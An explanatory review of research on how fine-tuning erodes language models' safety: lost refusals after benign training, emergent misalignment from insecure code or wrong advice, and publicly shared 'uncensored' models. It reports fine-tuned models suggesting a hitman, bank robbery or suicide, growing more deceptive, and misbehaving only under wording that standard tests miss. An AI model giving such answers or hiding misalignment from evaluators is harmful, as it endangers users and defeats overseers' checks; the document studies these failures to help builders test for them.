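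In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two models whose developers had put great effort into safety training. One was Meta's open-weight Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's hosted service.

They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also connected Llama 2 to an image-processing model and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs pictures with questions and answers. They trained each model for one pass through the data. The collections represented the data that a well-meaning customer might use.

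The researchers tested the models with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The table gives a strict form of this rate that counts only answers graded 5, not partly harmful ones.

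| Training data | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | – | – |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 gave fully harmful answers to 53 of 330 requests, up from one. The starting rates vary because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The researchers used the same prompt before and after training, so it can't explain the increase. Even after training, both models gave fully harmful answers to less than a third of the requests. Training on deliberately harmful examples raised the rate much further, to as high as 91.8%.

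The loss of refusals also varied by topic. The models were consistently more likely to comply with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with others, so a builder who tested only requests about violence could miss much of the loss.

The GPT-3.5 result comes closest to a no-code user's experience because the researchers could only upload a file and set the number of passes through it. But they were specialists who knew to test for refusals afterwards. The same is true of the later studies, none of which observed non-experts.

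### What the training rewards

The formula for fine-tuning explains why refusals have no protection. Each of the *m* training examples has a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and the reply *a* that the builder wants. The original parameters are *θ*, and training looks for the change Δ*θ* that makes this loss as small as possible:

Loss = −Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; *θ* + Δ*θ*), summed over *i* = 1 to *m*

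Here *p* is the probability that the changed model gives to the supplied reply. It is the product of the probabilities of the reply's successive words or pieces of words, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Minimising the loss therefore means making the supplied replies as likely as possible.

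Every term in the sum comes from the user's file, so if the file contains no harmful requests, no term depends on how the model answers them. Suppose two changes to the parameters fit the clinic's replies equally well, but one keeps the refusals and the other removes them. Both have the same loss, so minimizing it does not favor the change that keeps the refusals.

Holding back some of the doctor's examples as a test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because they come from the same file and contain no harmful requests.

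However, the formula doesn't reward losing refusals. If the parameters behind refusals played no part in ordinary answers, training on ordinary answers wouldn't change them, so something about those answers must disrupt these parameters.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the answers from that of the training process. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, write new answers. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers reduced its safety much less than fine-tuning it on the original ones, and one pass through its own Dolly answers made it safer. The formula suggests this is because a model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so training has less to change.

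### Safety in the first words

One explanation is that safety training acts mostly on the opening of an answer. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) cites later work by Qi and others that found this "shallow" pattern. A model usually continues the way it began, whether it opened with "I'm sorry" or with the first step of a list. Ordinary training examples begin with the answer, so each one makes the model a little more likely to start answering directly.

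Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on models that had lost their refusals. They first gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, with 256 examples for one version and about 10,000 for another, until neither complied with any harmful test request. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of each version on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, which raised harmful compliance to 85.7% in the first and 59.6% in the second. Making answers start with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rates to 34.9% and 2.1% without further training.

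Much of the ability to refuse had therefore survived. But the first version still complied with a third of the requests even when its response opened with an apology, so the first words can't fully explain the loss of refusals.

Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal signals as it chose its first word. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's values from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result is weaker than it sounds because a model calculates its next word directly from the final layer, so nearly any difference in behaviour would show up there.

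*DataShield* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmless data could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply.

Refusals also came back quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples had made models comply with harmful requests, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring that compliance back to zero. The repaired models still did well on tests of knowledge and reading, but a model can score well on those and yet refuse too much. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model trained on a single fixed refusal rejected every harmful request and all 200 harmless ones.

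### Refusals that depend on few parameters

Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the model, so even small changes can disrupt them. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that safety training changes a model's parameters only slightly. *AsFT* describes the result as a "narrow safety basin", a small region of parameter values in which the model stays safe. Some changes quickly take the model out of this region, while others keep it inside.

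The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that used no new training data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to the parameters of Llama 2. The model stopped refusing harmful requests while the quality of its ordinary answers was still declining slowly. Refusals are evidently more fragile than general usefulness, at least in that model.

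Guo and colleagues measured how strongly small parameter changes affect a model's different abilities. The most sensitive directions of change accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for answering science questions. After training on 100 ordinary examples, sensitivity in one component of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

However, safety does not seem to be separate from a model's other abilities. In another estimate by Guo and colleagues, refusals depended on about eight important directions and science questions on about eleven, which is not a large difference. Paramkusham cites work that could not cleanly separate the directions that matter for safety from those that matter for general ability. If these directions overlap, ordinary training will sometimes disturb refusals because it has to change the same parameters.

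### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

The content of the file matters too. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and others, which found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. Such examples may resemble compliant answers to harmful requests, which are often written as numbered steps. The eye doctor's instructions for putting in eye drops would also be written as numbered steps.

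Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how much each one pulled the parameters away from safety, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 ranked least dangerous. Harmful compliance still reached 52.7% under one ranking method and 66.7% under another, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. In one of six comparisons, the supposedly safer examples did more damage than random ones. Avoiding the riskiest examples therefore didn't prevent the loss of refusals, though the choice of examples affected how large it was.

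Some datasets do no visible harm. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on samples from Orca, another collection of instructions and answers. The model complied with 0% of harmful requests after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000, whereas training on Dolly and Alpaca produced rates of 16% and 18.5%. Orca resembled a set of safety examples slightly more than the other two did, but the similarity was so low that Kim and colleagues doubted it could explain the result. A builder who read the three files would have had no obvious way to tell which one was safe.

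Wang and colleagues propose that an example's risk depends on what it requires the model to change. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions. If the training file includes a normal answer to such a question, the model learns to answer something it used to refuse, and this change can spread to harmful requests. A clinic might cause this by accident if its file contained many frank, correct answers about overdoses that the original model was too cautious to give. Wang and colleagues didn't test clinical data, so the clinic example is a guess.

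Their account also explains why most ordinary data should do little harm. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 3% of a sample of ordinary Alpaca questions, so the training answers rarely taught it to answer something it would have refused. Ordinary data did comparatively little damage in their experiments. After training on 1,000 Alpaca examples, three models' responses to one set of harmful requests had average harmfulness grades between 1.00 and 1.13 out of 5, where 1 is a clear refusal.

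### The dispute over training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of refusals. Three settings matter most in their experiments. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. The batch size is the number of examples averaged for each adjustment. Gradient accumulation combines several batches into one adjustment, which has much the same effect as a larger batch.

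A high learning rate and small batches change the model's parameters in large, erratic steps. If refusals work only within a narrow range of parameter values, such steps can easily push the parameters outside it. Ordinary answers remain good over a wider range, so the model may still seem fine to someone who checks only how well it does the task.

Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of settings on three models trained on Dolly, and compared the best with a standard run. They used 520 direct harmful requests and a separate set of requests designed to get round refusals:

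| Model | Direct requests, standard run | Direct requests, best settings | Evasive requests, standard run | Evasive requests, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% |

Better settings removed 63% to 79% of the harmful answers to direct requests but helped much less with evasive requests. The comparison leaves out the original models' scores, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining harm came from fine-tuning. On Alpaca, better settings reduced Llama 2's rate from 18.5% to 8.1%.

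Kim and colleagues present their 16% as the level of harm that earlier work had reported, but the match with Qi and colleagues' figures is largely a coincidence. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 in batches of 128, as its official guidelines recommended, while Kim and colleagues' standard run used batches of eight on each of two processors. Kim and colleagues therefore improved on a rougher procedure than the one Qi and colleagues used, and they didn't show how much better tuning would reduce the loss of refusals at the recommended settings.

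The two teams also counted harm differently. For their main figures, Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!". By that rule, an answer that called car theft illegal and then explained how to do it would count as safe. When GPT-4o graded the answers instead, there was still an improvement, but it looked smaller. Llama 2's average harm score after training on Dolly fell from 1.59 to 1.34 out of 5.

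Both teams agree that settings matter, but they disagree about whether good settings can prevent the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory that there are fundamental limits to how well a model can keep its safety while gaining a new skill, depending partly on how similar the datasets are. Kim and colleagues' results with Orca show that the loss can be close to zero in practice, but the 13% and 18% remaining for Qwen and Phi show that careful tuning doesn't always bring it that low.

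LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, also limits how far a model can move. In Kim and colleagues' tests it did slightly better than the best settings for full training, with a rate of 3.7% for Llama 2. Guo and colleagues compared full training with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, using Alpaca. They also gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%:

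| Training | Harmful compliance | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All parameters, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All parameters, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full training damaged the model so much here that its answers were close to guesses. General ability fell by nearly 14 points after 100 examples, which is hardly the mild loss Guo and colleagues describe. They used a learning rate two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues had taken from the official guidelines, batches of 20 instead of 128, and five passes through the data instead of one. Kim and colleagues would predict much of the collapse from such settings. A builder who tested the model on ordinary questions might also notice that something was wrong.

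The last row is more worrying because nothing in the model's ordinary answers would have alerted the builder. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the model answered almost half of the harmful requests but lost only about three points on MMLU. The same training barely changed how often Qwen 2.5 7B answered harmful requests, from 7.3% to 9.1%, so a procedure that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

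### What this means for users who accept the defaults

If settings cause much of the loss, whoever chooses the defaults has a large influence on safety. In a hosted service, the provider chooses most of them. In 2023, OpenAI's customers could set only the number of passes through the data. By June 2025 they could also choose a batch size of up to 32, according to Fraser and colleagues, but the company didn't specify the training method. When an AI agent trains the model, the agent picks any settings that the user doesn't specify.

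A provider that chooses training settings carefully could protect many users who don't know what a learning rate is. But the same settings are unlikely to suit every model and dataset. Kim and colleagues found good settings by trial and error, which they describe as costly, and each trial requires a safety test as well as a training run.

Providers and users also have a reason to choose settings by task performance, which can lead them to a less safe model. Kim and colleagues' safer settings raised Llama 2's score for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 when it was fine-tuned on Dolly, but lowered it from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. Someone who compared only the Alpaca scores would have picked the model that complied with harmful requests more than twice as often.

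Neither Qi and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested the default settings of a current no-code tool. In the closest recent test, Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's web interface, and the model became less likely to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the training itself was harmless.

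### Results on newer open models

Studies of newer open-weight models disagree about how often ordinary data causes a serious loss of refusals. In addition to testing Alpaca, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on either 1,000 examples of chat summarisation or 1,000 school maths problems. Harmful compliance was 2% after training on the summarisation examples and 3% after the maths problems. They used LoRA with batches of only four examples, so small batches don't always cause a serious loss of refusals.

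In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models on maths, science and reading tasks, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Safety usually got worse during the first two passes through the training data and improved later. By the fifth pass, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were about as safe as at the start. Qwen3 4B, which had begun with a high rate of harmful answers, had become safer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, became more harmful on average.

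Paramkusham adapted three small models to medicine, law and finance, which is closer to the eye doctor's project. In the two that had been through safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Google's Gemma 2 2B after training on medical questions. Those questions came mostly from medical licensing exams, and their answers are short, unlike a clinic's replies to patients.

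Other studies found larger losses. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, which are moderate settings. However, they describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to versions without that training, which would have had fewer refusals to lose.

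*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the same set of school maths problems that did little harm in Wang and colleagues' test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that one training pass through Dolly clearly made Llama 3.1 8B and the 14B and 32B Qwen 2.5 models more harmful. That study used a learning rate five times as high as Wang and colleagues', which may account for some of the difference.

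Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore does not always weaken refusals, but the problem is not limited to models from 2023. General datasets such as Dolly and Alpaca seem to weaken refusals more than narrow tasks with short answers do, though the results for maths data conflict. The open models tested have at most 32 billion parameters, so the studies are weak evidence about the much larger open-weight models now available.

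### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. In Paramkusham's first results, a scoring error inflated Llama 3.2 1B's compliance rate several times over, making the model's safety seem to have collapsed. The model often wrote "I can’t" with a curly apostrophe, but the scoring program looked for a straight one, so it counted those refusals as compliance.

A language model used as a judge can make the opposite kind of mistake from the one Kim and colleagues' word list is prone to. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, the model often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these useless replies unsafe. A similar error may have inflated Guo and colleagues' figure of 71.2% for the model that scored close to chance on MMLU, although they used a different judge.

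Chance also affects how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of harmful requests in one run and 82% in another. The same model can also respond differently to the same request in separate conversations. When asked to insult Asian students, one of their models replied with a reprimand the first time and produced the insults the second time.

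Compliance isn't always harmful. When one fine-tuned model was asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, it offered a bland remark about the economy, and the scoring program counted this as compliance. The harmful compliance rate measures how often a model fails to refuse, but the damage to a user depends on what the model writes.

### How many requests a builder should try

A builder can check for lost refusals by sending the same harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one, both with the system prompt that will be used in deployment. This requires no code, but a handful of requests can miss the problem. Suppose the eye doctor's model complies with 5% of dangerous requests, about the rate that Kim and colleagues reached with their best settings for Llama 2. If she sends ten such requests, the chance that the model refuses them all is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With 100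 requests, the chance falls to 0.6%.

The requests should cover different kinds of harm, since refusals are lost unevenly across them, and some should be worded to get round a refusal. She should also try harmless questions that sound alarming, such as what to do after swallowing eye drops by mistake, because a model that refused those would also fail her patients.

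## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour elsewhere

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Training data that is wrong in one narrow way can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model starts giving harmful answers to innocent questions on subjects the data never covered.

### Code with hidden security flaws

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes the experiment that revealed the effect, first reported in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

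The model learned the task, writing insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. One answer told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. Another told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

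The researchers chose these questions, so 20% is not the rate in ordinary conversation. The rate also depends on the model. It was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect was much smaller in weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests didn't show the same broad misbehaviour.

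### The same code, requested openly

In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

Both versions contained the same code, so the flaws alone don't explain the result. The researchers hypothesize that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program seems malicious, but giving a teacher the flawed examples she asked for does not. If they are right, training on the first kind of reply makes the model act more like a malicious assistant in general.

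A later test weakens the evidence from the control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the openly requested insecure code and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, mentioning class preparation and legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone was not the cause. GPT-4o trained on the openly requested code reached only 0.3%.

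The way users ask for the code in the training data clearly changes what the model learns. But in GPT-4.1, including an innocent reason for the request partly confined the misbehaviour to conversations like those in training, where the standard questions could not reveal it.

### Bad advice instead of bad code

Few non-experts would train a model on sabotaged code, but wrong advice could easily end up in a company's files. Betley and colleagues cite other researchers who fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and found that the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

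In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the questions. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

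Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a builder who only skims the file is likely to miss them. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), format alone can also greatly affect how well bad data induces misalignment, and the medical, financial and sports data all consist of people asking for advice and getting it. A support inbox, which a builder might use as training data, has the same format.

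A careless builder's training file would contain correct answers as well as wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. With code, it appeared once three quarters of the examples were insecure.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o and reported noticeable effects for health, finance and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. Their paper is hard to rely on because its results contradict its conclusion, where they warn of a dramatic loss of safety at 10% wrong data. They also set the model to give its most probable answer each time, which can hide harmful answers that appear only occasionally.

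### A model that also reads images

The problem also affects models that accept pictures. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They then tested it on 250 everyday pictures with questions and on 150 text-only prompts. For each question, they collected three answers and kept the most harmful, which a judge model scored from 0 to 100.

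The fine-tuned model's average severity score was 70.7 with pictures and 41.2 with text alone, while the original model scored 1.4 with pictures. These scores rate the worst of three answers, so they can't be compared with the 20% for GPT-4o. The racism was overt and deliberate, unlike a careless builder's mistakes. Some of the harm measured with pictures may also be the trained stereotyping applied to new photographs of people.

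With a smaller LoRA adapter (fewer added parameters), the model scored 1.2 on text and 39.1 with pictures, so a builder who only typed a few questions would have thought it was safe. Gulati and Raval also report 39.1, with the same margin of error, for a model trained on data that was only 10% harmful. Two different experiments are unlikely to match so exactly, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

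### Features for a persona

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to find out why fine-tuning it on bad car advice led it to suggest bank robbery. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

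The researchers gave GPT-4o the same test questions before and after training it on wrong answers, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They added each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activations to test whether it could cause harmful answers, and subtracted it from a misaligned model's activations to test whether it could prevent them. Ten features had the strongest effects.

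The most powerful feature, named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Their explanation begins with the model's original training, in which it learned to imitate many kinds of speaker. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars rewards any change that makes that advice more probable, even if the change also affects answers on other subjects. Strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character makes the wrong advice more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

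A model could learn to give bad advice only about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn such a narrow behaviour, but that the broad one is more stable and efficient. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant patterns can be found in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. The experiments that add or subtract these patterns are good evidence that they affect behaviour. The explanation of why training strengthens them is plausible but less directly tested.

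### How much corrective training it took

Further training can quickly reduce this misalignment. Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code GPT-4o model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. However, later in the retraining, the model given health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. Correct data from another field may therefore stop the misalignment in other areas without fully correcting the original fault.

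The most relevant repair for a clinic comes from Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, who trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat. It gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of 56 open questions, counting repeated answers to each. Epifano then trained it on 1,712 more examples of one of three kinds:

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
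| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Corrected answers to some of the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

Even after the best repair, the model's medical answers scored 10.5 points out of 100 below the original model's.

Epifano also tried cleaning the data before training. Deleting half of the bad answers barely helped, leaving the rate at 26.3%, but replacing them with correct answers reduced it to 14.1%. A builder who finds bad answers should therefore correct them rather than delete them, if possible.

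The vision-language model recovered less well. Gulati and Raval retrained it on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated field, and its score with pictures fell from 70.7 to 40.8.

A low misalignment score after corrective training can also be misleading. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When it was instructed to answer in the form of computer code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

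### A clinic's support bot

Suppose the eye doctor's clinic fine-tunes a support bot on 6,000 old replies to patients. A former employee wrote a quarter of them and often gave wrong advice, such as telling patients to rinse their contact lenses in tap water. The doctor tests the bot on 50 typical questions about appointments, lenses and eye drops. The answers are polite and sound like the clinic's own replies, so she puts the bot online.

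She could have two problems. The bot may repeat the employee's mistakes, and it may also behave badly when a patient asks about something else. Different tests find different problems:

| Test | Finds wrong eye-care advice? | Finds harm on other subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to old replies kept out of training | No | No |
| Multiple-choice medical exam | Probably not | No |
| A clinician checks written answers to patients' questions | Yes | Rarely |
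| Openly harmful requests | No | Not reliably |
| Open questions on other subjects, asked many times | No | Often |
| The same questions, worded like patients' messages | Sometimes | More often |

If the bot's answers are graded against old replies, it could even score higher for repeating the mistakes, because the old replies contain them too. In Epifano's tests, training on bad medical advice changed scores on medical exams by less than one percentage point, but when a judge model graded written answers to new medical questions, the score fell from 93 to below 40. A model can evidently still choose the right option in an exam after it has learned to write bad advice.

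The doctor could look for harm on other subjects by comparing her model with the original, as in the test for lost refusals, but with open questions such as what to do when bored, how to make money quickly or how to handle a bad marriage. She should ask each question many times, because a handful of answers can easily miss a rare fault.

A few questions can also account for most of the misaligned answers. Of the 71 that Epifano collected for one analysis, 67 were answers to a single question about gender roles. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight behaviours separately and found changes that the usual eight questions missed. Models trained on one set of wrong maths answers scored zero for misalignment on those questions but had become more deceptive.

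The wording of the test questions matters most when the training data is a mixture of good and bad, as the clinic's is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. If the clinic's mistakes are mostly about contact lenses, the doctor should ask some unrelated questions that mention contact lenses. She should also include photographs if patients can send them.

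Checking the file before training would catch some problems, but not all. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on examples that were all acceptable in their own setting taught models behaviour that was wrong in another. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. Similarly, a clinic's bot that learns to ask patients with eye pain for their medical history might also ask someone who only wants to know about parking.

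Activity in the toxic persona feature might give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any harmful answers appeared in their tests. But measuring it requires access to the model's internal activations, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't normally have.

### How likely such an accident is

The clinic example probably makes broad misalignment look more likely than it is. In most of the experiments, language models wrote the bad data on request, so it was wrong in a consistent way. But an employee's mistakes are scattered among correct replies and don't suggest malice.

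The best evidence on mistakes that occur naturally in training data is reassuring. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human-written material, including wrong maths solutions and insecure code from public projects. Some models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent, and models trained on good human data had a similar problem. Models that remained coherent had misalignment scores below 1%, and their toxic persona feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues don't rule out the effect for other human data, and they didn't test wrong medical replies.

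How much narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured how far each moved from its original behaviour (0) towards the worst possible (1). The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, although the training method may not have altered much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. The study found no clear link between model size and the amount of change, whereas *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among those with more than 200 billion parameters.

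Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted it because their model kept improving at its task after misalignment began. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping early usually prevented the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate, an alternative when a service doesn't let customers stop early, removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

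There may be no documented case of a business causing emergent misalignment by accident. In the closest example in these studies, Wang and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including requests for self-harm instructions, and used only for internal evaluations. The model had also begun to recommend suicide to people who asked harmless questions about personal problems, which nobody had intended. Its training data deliberately included dangerous answers, so it is a poor match for a clinic's mistakes. However, further training on harmless human-written data raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level.

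## Modified open models in public repositories

Most of the fine-tuning results so far come from laboratories, where researchers chose both the models and the data. Public repositories show what other people make and share. Hugging Face hosts most of the modified language models, and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, became the main source of models that imitate real people. The number of unsafe models on both sites has grown rapidly. Easier tools may have caused this growth, but the increasing supply of open-weight models may have caused it too.

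### Language models with their refusals removed

Some people modify open-weight language models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then publish the results, often with "uncensored" in the name. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for such terms and found 8,608 repositories as of September 2025, most of them holding a single model. The site had recorded 43.1 million downloads from these repositories. That is a small share of its total downloads, since one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

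Download counts can overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a new rented machine may download it again. The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can match models that still refuse harmful requests.

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, covering subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. On average, the modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Some models small enough for a home computer complied as readily as much larger ones. Sokhansanj chose the 20 to cover the main model families, with a preference for large and recent models, so 80% isn't an estimate for all 8,608 modified models.

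A newer audit, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates original modified models from copies that someone else has compressed to run on ordinary computers. It lists 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other counts differ because they use different definitions. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models made with one type of method, up from about 600 in 2024, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) puts the total for all methods at about 11,000. The 3,471 originals come closest to the number of times someone removed a model's refusals, but a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy.

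A few accounts supply most users. Five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj counted, and three produced 52% of the compressed copies in the later audit. The largest of these takes requests from the public, so a person who can't modify or compress a model can ask someone who can. Removal is also difficult because deleting an original model doesn't delete its copies.

### Ordinary fine-tunes

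The makers of these models meant to remove refusals, but a non-expert is more likely to do it by accident while training a model to give better answers about medicine or code. Searching for "uncensored" won't find such a model, because its maker doesn't know anything is wrong. The number of accidentally unsafe models on Hugging Face is unknown and could be much larger than 3,471.

One of the five unmodified models Sokhansanj tested came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text from its own larger R1 model. It complied with 39% of the unsafe requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. A single model can't show how common this is, and the test doesn't establish that fine-tuning caused the higher rate. Still, since a specialist company released a model like this, an amateur could too.

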